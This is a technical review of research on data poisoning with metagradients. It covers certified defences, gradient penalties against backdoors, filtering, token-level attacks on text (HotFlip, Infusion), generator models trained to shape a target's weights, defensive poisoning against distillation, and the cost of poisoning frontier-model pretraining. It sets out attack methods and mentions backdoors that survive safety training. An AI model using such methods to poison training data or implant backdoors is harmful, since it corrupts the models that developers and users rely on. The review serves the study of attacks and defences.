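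The attacker in that test could not change labels and could move each image by a distance of at most 1, although the guarantee also covered a change of the same size to the test image. The CIFAR-10 attacker can move an image by about 55, enough to turn a black image white. The noise soon stops helping as the changes get larger. On the full MNIST set, a limit of 2 gave nearly the same guarantee as no limit. The method also takes a lot of computation because it uses 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

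### Bounding every model that training could produce

A certificate for a single model has to cover every dataset the attacker could create. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by keeping a range for each parameter instead of a single value. At every training step, it computes the largest and smallest update each parameter could receive, given the permitted poison and the current ranges, and widens the ranges accordingly. If every model within the final ranges classifies a test image correctly, no permitted poison can make the trained model misclassify it.

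The two-step example from earlier shows how the range method works and why its bounds are loose. The weight starts at 0, the input is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose the attacker can set the label anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. After one step the weight lies between 0.15 and 0.25. After two, the actual range is 0.285 to 0.475, but the range method gives 0.275 to 0.485 because it combines the lowest weight with the update that belongs to the highest. It therefore certifies a maximum validation loss of 1.488, while the true maximum is 1.471.

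This error compounds because each real step multiplies differences between weights by 0.9, while the range method multiplies the width by 1.1. After 100 steps, the true range is about 1 wide and the certified range is about 13,780 wide. The CIFAR-10 training runs were much longer than 100 steps. The researchers found that they often needed larger batches or fewer epochs to get meaningful guarantees, and that the bounds are particularly loose when there are more than two classes.

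Mixed-integer programming is an exact alternative, in which a solver searches over continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices together. In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published a method that expresses the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one such problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver's upper bound limits the damage any attack can do. If an attack's damage equals that bound, the attack is provably the worst possible.

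Exact ranges take far more computation. In a test from the 2025 work, a model with ten parameters learned from 128 points, and the attacker could flip one label. The range method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact mixed-integer calculation reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

The table compares what the two methods have handled with the CIFAR-10 attack.

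| Data | Part of the model being trained | Attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Range method* | | |
| Household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Small changes to up to 10,000 examples |
| MNIST, reduced to 32 features | Small classifier | Labels only |
| Retinal scans, two classes | Last layer of a small convolutional network | Small pixel changes and wrong labels, up to 10% of each batch |
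| Road images with steering angles | Last layers of a convolutional network | Small changes to the angles |
| *Mixed-integer method* | | |
| Iris flowers, 80 examples | One linear layer | Any replacement of 8 examples |
| Diabetes patients, 320 examples | One linear layer | Limited changes to 50 target values |
| Two interlocking half-moons, 100 points | One linear layer with 9 inputs | Label flips |
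| *Metagradient attack* | | |
| CIFAR-10, 40,000 images | All of ResNet-9 | Any pixels and labels in 1,000 images |

Some of these budgets exceed the CIFAR-10 attack's 2.5%, but the models are much smaller or mostly frozen, and the attacker usually has much less freedom. For the retinal scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning when an attacker could alter about 500 of the 6,000 images in a batch by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel. On MNIST, the range method took seconds and an ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours, but the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every test.

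The mixed-integer method reaches its limit even sooner. On the half-moons dataset, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. For larger budgets, the solver still gave a valid but inexact bound. Both methods also assume a fixed initialisation and data order, so each certificate covers one training run.

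### Penalising large input gradients

A developer can also try to reduce sensitivity without a guarantee. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, adds a penalty to the training loss for responding strongly to small changes in the input pixels:

$$\ell(x;\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x;\theta)\|^2$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the finished model less sensitive to changes in an image, which is not the same as metasmoothness. For kernel ridge regression, a simpler method that Granziol uses as a model of very wide networks, the penalty provably reduces both the effect of clustered poison and the model's ability to fit its data.

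Granziol tested the penalty against backdoors in a 110-layer residual network trained on data that was 2% poisoned. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the share of triggered images that the network misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Training length | $\kappa = 10^4$ | $\kappa = 3 \times 10^4$ | $\kappa = 10^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | 80.9% / 82.1% | 79.2% / 72.0% | 75.2% / 6.6% |
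| 450 epochs | 84.2% / 88.2% | 82.3% / 82.0% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points but also restored most of the backdoor. Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off, but the gain in this table is modest. At an attack success rate of about 82%, longer training raised accuracy by 1.4 points, and at about 71% it made almost no difference.

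Nobody appears to have tried the penalty against accuracy-degrading poison. The penalty suppresses the strong response to one pattern that a backdoor relies on, but poison meant to lower accuracy on all images may not need such a pattern. The penalty also lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, while metagradient poison lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 10, so the defence would be hard to justify unless the developer expected an attack.

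### Finding the poison

The CIFAR-10 attack does nothing to hide its poison. A simple format check could reject the blended labels, and a model trained on trusted data would probably assign a high loss to distorted images with mismatched labels.

Even an imperfect filter could remove most of this poison. If it caught 95% of the 1,000 poisoned images and wrongly rejected 5% of the clean ones, it would discard 1,950 clean images and leave 50 poisoned ones, about 0.13% of the remaining set. There seems to be no published test of how well any filter works on metagradient poison or how much damage the remaining images would do.

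Many filters for regression judge examples by how well a model fits them. TRIM, for example, repeatedly trains on only the examples with the lowest loss. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* tests the stealthy attack mentioned earlier against such filters. A weight sets the balance between raising the validation loss and avoiding detection, and the researchers put both aims on a common scale to compare trade-offs.

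The researchers assume an attacker who does not know which defence the victim uses and optimises the poison against an unprotected model. The poison still got past the leading defences, and some of those defences left the model worse off than having none. Many filters need to know what share of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can make them discard useful examples or keep harmful ones. The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, avoids that estimate by rejecting points that fall too far outside a model's range of uncertainty. It did better than earlier defences when the poison was stealthy and plentiful.

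A metagradient attacker could use the same approach by subtracting any detection score with a usable gradient from the validation loss and running the same loop on the result. This would lower the score, making the poison harder to find but probably less harmful.

A developer with trusted validation data can also see the drop in accuracy that some poison causes. An accuracy of 78% where similar models reach 92% is a strong warning. The developer still wouldn't know which examples are responsible, but metagradients could help to find them, as they do in data attribution. DUTI, an earlier defence for regression, similarly looks for the training points that most influence the error on a small trusted set. Smooth training would make a metagradient search more reliable, so it can help the defender as well as the attacker. Nobody seems to have tried this defence against metagradient poison.

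Checking the finished model for traces of poison is less dependable. Granziol found that strong backdoor poison can make the loss, as a function of the pixels, curve most sharply in the direction of the trigger. But in the kernel model, poison can remain effective while this extra curvature almost vanishes, and in the network experiments, the backdoors began to work before it appeared.

### An attacker who can see the model during training

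A small share of valid images can cause a larger drop than the 14 points in the CIFAR-10 attack. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the model's current parameters at every training step and adds newly made images to every batch. The attacker does not see the clean images in the batch, but has a separate set of similar ones.

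The attack adapts a method from distributed learning, where several computers send gradients to a shared model and a malicious one can send anything. At each step, the attacker:

1. Estimates the clean gradient from the separate set of images.
2. Chooses a malicious gradient that would push the model in a harmful direction.
3. Adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their gradient resembles the malicious one as closely as possible.
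4. Adds the images to the batch.

Poisoned images may not be able to match the attacker's target gradient exactly, because an image has far fewer adjustable numbers than the network has parameters and so can produce only some of the possible gradients. An approximate match was still enough to ruin a small convolutional network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. With poison making up 1% of each batch, three of four runs diverged, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. All the poisoned images had valid pixel values. Requiring them to stay close to real photographs weakened the attack, and stopping training early limited the damage.

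The choice of optimiser mattered a lot. With Adam, which rescales the gradients, the same attack only slowed training. At 1% poison, the network's best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. At 20%, it fell to 62.1%, and the network took 22 epochs to reach it instead of 4.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, a defence that averages only the gradients that lie closest together. It made training more robust overall, but with 5% poison the strongest attack still did severe damage. The defence accepted about 91% of the poisoned images, because their gradients looked ordinary.

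This attacker has far more access than the metagradient attacker, who prepares 1,000 images before training and never sees the victim's parameters. Poisoning 1% of every batch for 50 epochs also takes about half as many new images as the training set contains. The researchers call their threat model impractical for now. The attack doesn't need smooth training, however, because the attacker adjusts the poison at every step and never has to predict how an image will affect the model thousands of steps later.

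## Extending the method to text and to other goals

The CIFAR-10 attack changes pixels in small steps. It can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, retrain, and compute a new slope. Text cannot be changed this gradually because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker has to replace a whole token, such as "cat" with "dog", rather than shift it slightly.

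A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has an ordinary gradient with respect to those numbers. But the poisoned document has to contain real tokens, so the attacker must round each edited embedding to that of the nearest token. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 1. If the attacker moves "cat" by 0.3, rounding undoes the edit. A move of 0.6 changes the word to "dog", but rounding lengthens the move to 1, where the slope measured at 0 may be a poor guide. Smooth training therefore helps the attacker less with text, because the attacker cannot take the short steps over which a gradient is reliable.

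Researchers have worked around this by changing how much each text counts, by using gradients to pick replacement tokens, and by training a second model to write the texts.

### Adjusting the weight of whole texts

The weight of a training example can vary continuously even if the example is text. Engstrom and colleagues used such weights to select training data. Each candidate text $x_i$ has a count $c_i$, the number of copies in the training set. The program trains on the current counts, but at one chosen step it adds $\sum_i z_i\,\ell(x_i;\theta)$ to the loss, with every $z_i$ equal to zero. The extra term does not change the run, but it gives the metagradient a slope $g_i$ for every candidate. The program then updates a random subset of the counts by one:

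$$c_i \leftarrow c_i - m_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for the texts in the subset and 0 for the rest, and no count can fall below zero. An attacker would replace the minus sign with a plus.

Engstrom and colleagues used this method to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B from 270,679 examples. Training on the selected data instead of the full set raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 35.2% to 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The selection showed signs of overfitting, because the method chose how many times to include each of the 270,679 examples based on only a handful of target examples.

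A poisoner could use the same method to find harmful combinations of ordinary texts, which would be hard to filter out. But the method can only repeat or drop existing texts, and few outsiders control how often a developer uses each document.

### Picking replacement tokens

HotFlip, a method from research on adversarial text, uses one gradient to score every possible substitution. If $e_r$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_w$ that of a candidate, the predicted change in the attacker's objective is

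$$(e_w - e_r)\cdot\nabla_{e_r} f$$

The program makes the substitution with the highest score and repeats the process. The prediction is still a straight line drawn across a jump.

Another technique gives each position in the text a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model the corresponding average of embeddings. The optimiser can then move gradually from "cat" to "dog", but it must eventually choose one token for each position. *Winter Soldier* (2025) chooses by sampling from the final distribution. It searches for text whose gradient resembles that of a secret sequence, so that training on the poison moves the model much as training on the secret would. It does not differentiate through training.

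Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, applied influence functions to both images and text. Their method picks the 100 training examples whose influence scores best suit the attacker's goal and edits them along the estimated gradient

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_x\big[\,v\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\hat\theta)\,\big], \qquad v = (\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)$$

Here $\phi$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters, $\hat G$ an approximation to the Hessian, and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The expression has the same form as one training step's contribution to the exact metagradient. The exact calculation uses the parameters at each step where the example appears, with a different vector $a_{t+1}$ each time. Infusion uses the final parameters and a single vector $v$, so it need not replay training.

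On CIFAR-10, the goal was to make a small residual network assign one test image to a chosen class. The researchers edited 100 of 45,000 training images, about 0.2%, and repeated only the last of ten epochs. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The network predicted the chosen class in 10% of experiments before the edits, because the researchers tried all ten classes for each image, and in 37% afterward. In the 1,800 experiments that required a change in prediction, the network switched to the chosen class 547 times, or 30%.

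Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the gradient helped. A cruder attack, which replaced the 100 images with copies of the test image labelled as the chosen class, worked better than Infusion. Infusion's advantage is that its edits are hard to see. Its effect shrank when the researchers repeated more of the training, as one would expect from a gradient calculated at the end of a run.

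The results for text were much weaker. The researchers used a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on 2.12 million short children's stories, and tried to make it predict one animal's name in place of another's. They edited 100 stories, changing about 19 tokens in each, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The chosen name's probability rose more than those of other animals, but it overtook the correct name at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. The edits were also easy to notice, as in a story that began "Once upon a stern there one".

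Rosser and colleagues also tested a small transformer that had learned to encrypt text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They changed the embeddings directly, which a real attacker could not do. The attack mostly strengthened wrong answers that were already fairly likely under the model, and it could not overcome a confident correct answer.

Better gradients might improve these results. In the tests described earlier, exact metagradients predicted the effects of removing data far more accurately than influence functions did. But Infusion's text experiments combined approximate gradients with discrete tokens, a tiny share of poison and a larger training set. Nobody has repeated them with exact metagradients, so we don't know which of these factors mattered most.

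### Training a model to write the data

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, combined exact metagradients with a language model that writes the training texts. The generator is a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, and its prompt asks it to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. Each round has four stages:

1. The generator writes several paraphrases of each article.
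2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on them, with a weight of 1 on every text.
3. The program measures how well the trained target meets the researchers' goal $\Phi$ and computes the metagradient of $\Phi$ with respect to the weights.
4. Each text's slope becomes its reward, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write texts with high rewards.

The program never has to differentiate with respect to a word. It uses the metagradient as the reward because this gives a separate number for each text, which indicates which texts helped. Using $\Phi$ itself would give only one number for the whole dataset.

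If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the generator writes text $x$, the update to the generator follows

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\,\nabla\log\pi(x_i)$$

with the second gradient taken over the generator's own parameters. The reasoning is that if an update makes a text twice as likely, future datasets will contain it about twice as often, which resembles doubling its weight now. The two are not identical. They produce the same training step on average, but the random variation around that average differs.

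Thrush and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error. For $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate $\alpha$ and batch size $B$, the gap between this update and the ideal one is of order

$$\alpha^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\alpha T}$$

so large batches and a small learning rate make the approximation better. The theorem assumes that the generator's log-probabilities have bounded first and second derivatives, that $\Phi$ is bounded and does not change too steeply, and that the target's training loss is smooth and convex. It also assumes a form of metasmoothness, namely a limit on how sharply the expected result of weighted training curves as the generator changes. Convexity matters in the proof because it stops training from driving two nearby runs apart. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the successful experiments used Adam, which the theorem does not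 cover. The proof therefore explains why the method is reasonable without guaranteeing that it works on a real language model.

### A QR code in GPT-2's weights

The researchers chose strange goals to test how precisely the generator could control the target. One experiment aimed to write a QR code into a 21 × 21 patch of GPT-2's output weights, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. A weight counted as one colour if training raised it and as the other if training lowered it. Each of the 200 rounds used 98,304 paraphrases and 96 training steps. Training on the finished generator's texts produced a code that a phone could scan, though the researchers could afford only one run.

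They compared versions of the method on a smaller pattern, the number 67 drawn in 42 pixels. Some generators learned from metagradients computed through 96 steps of the target's training, and others through 8 steps or 1. All versions processed the same total number of texts. For the final test, they always trained GPT-2 for 96 steps. Adam with several steps worked best, and more steps generally made the results more stable. Only Adam with 96 steps got every pixel right, and it did so only in a second run with a different sample of articles. When the goal was instead to shrink the output weights overall, the one-step version stopped improving early.

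SGD failed at both tasks, although the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates for it and did not tune Adam's at all. The formulas suggest one reason. With a single SGD step, a text's reward is just the product of its own gradient and the gradient of the goal. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient $g$, and its first step is proportional to $g/\sqrt{g^2+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}$. The derivative of that expression is

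$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}{(g^2+\varepsilon_{\text{root}})^{3/2}}$$

With the researchers' setting of $10^{-9}$, this is about 32,000 at $g=0$ but about 1 at $g=0.001$. Most of a text's reward therefore comes from shifting parameters whose gradients nearly cancel out across the batch, an effect the SGD reward doesn't capture at all. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in their arithmetic model. Over 100-step stretches, exact metagradients predicted the results of retraining well, but a simple product of gradients at one checkpoint predicted almost nothing about them.

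The paraphrases that encoded the 67 still read like ordinary, if clumsy, machine-written summaries. One described the career of a German rally co-driver. But when the goal was to shrink the output weights, the generator ended up producing gibberish.

With other goals, the generator learned something recognisable. When the researchers rewarded it for improving the target's predictions of Spanish text, it began to write in Spanish, although the articles and the prompt were in English. They then trained two models on 10 million tokens of text from each generator and measured perplexity on Spanish passages, where lower means better predictions. The last row of the table shows the results of fine-tuning the models instead on about 2,300 real passages of the same kind.

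| Extra training text | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 204.3 | 163.0 |
| Paraphrases from the original generator | 218.4 | 144.8 |
| Generator trained with SGD metagradients | 53.6 | 33.6 |
| Generator trained with Adam metagradients | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Actual passages of the same kind | 17.9 | 14.3 |

The generator had learned only from metagradients through a single training step on the Instruct model, but its data still worked over a much longer run and on the Base model. This is encouraging for transferring such data. The SGD version also helped a lot here, even though most of its texts were not in Spanish.

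None of these experiments is an attack that degrades accuracy. The QR code involves 441 of about 39 million output weights, and at the learning rate used, each weight could change by only about 0.0005. A pattern that small may have no noticeable effect on what GPT-2 writes. The generator also wrote the target's entire training set for that stage, so its texts never had to outweigh a large majority of clean data. The method accepts any differentiable quantity as its goal, so an attacker could choose validation loss, but Thrush and colleagues did not test this or try poisoning only a small share of the training data.

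### Poisoning to protect data

A data owner may want to raise the loss of any model trained on the data without permission. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) altered the teacher's written reasoning so that students would learn less from it, while keeping the final answers correct.

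Their main gradient method estimates the effect of a text by differentiating through one training step of a stand-in student, which amounts to truncated unrolling with $K=1$. It moves the token embeddings in the direction that raises the student's test loss, then rounds each to the nearest real token. They also tried HotFlip with 30 substitutions per text, which had little effect.

Asking a language model to rewrite the reasoning worked much better. The researchers tried about 30 versions of the instruction, trained three small stand-in students on the output of each, and kept the version that lowered their accuracy most. That version specified a formal, obscure and densely technical style. The table shows students' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after different kinds of training.

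| Student | Original reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The largest drop was 61.3 points. The teacher's accuracy rose slightly, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. Paraphrasing the rewritten texts before training made the students perform even worse. Because the drop is measured against students who saw the original reasoning, much of it may come from students failing to learn rather than from the text damaging abilities they already had.

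The comparison does not show that exact metagradients would also do worse, because the gradient methods it tested accounted for only the next training step and had to round their results. But the instruction search had the advantage of choosing among a few dozen instructions instead of an enormous number of token combinations. It also scored each instruction by training students, so it did not need a gradient or smoothness. The language model kept the text readable.

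Gradients did better on continuous data. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, mentioned earlier, distorted the control signals of a simulated electric motor to mislead an eavesdropper. The researchers trained 30 networks on clean signals and averaged the gradients of their prediction errors with respect to the inputs. These are gradients of finished models, as in adversarial examples, not metagradients. New networks trained on the distorted signals typically had worst-case errors 2.1 to 2.4 times as large as those of networks trained on signals with equally strong random noise. For N4SID, a standard method for fitting linear models, the ratio was about 9, although its errors were smaller overall.

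The researchers think N4SID may have performed worse because the distortion was nearly the same each time the motor started and nearly reversed each time it stopped. A simple repeated distortion, designed without gradients, might therefore work about as well, but they compared theirs only with random signals. An eavesdropper who averaged many starts could also detect such a regular distortion. The researchers intend the method for decoy systems, because distorting a working machine's signals could disrupt the machine.

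### How far the method has scaled

The largest model in these metagradient experiments is Gemma-2B, with about two billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, so the states that REPLAY had to save were much smaller than the full model. They also used metagradients to select CLIP's training data. Their improvement over the previous best method was about as large as that method's improvement over random selection.

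Training a language model from scratch has proved harder. Lee and colleagues had the longest run, at 30,518 steps, but their model had only 86 million parameters and the metagradients were almost useless. Thrush and colleagues covered 96 steps with GPT-2, but only one step with the billion-parameter Llama because they lacked computing power.

Attacking the pretraining of a leading model this way would be far more demanding. For a model with a trillion parameters, trained with Adam for 100,000 steps, each saved state would take about 12 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. REPLAY with $k=8$ would need to store about 44 of these states, which would take more than 500 terabytes. Computing one metagradient would also take several times as much computation as the pretraining itself. An attacker would almost certainly have to optimise the poison on a much smaller model and hope that it also worked on the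 large one.

No one appears to have published a case of using metagradients to find a small share of documents that lowers a large language model's general accuracy, or of such poison surviving full pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that their attack would survive either stage. For narrower goals, an attacker may not need gradients. The same paper cites earlier work in which explicit examples making up only 0.001% of the training data implanted backdoors that persisted through later safety training.
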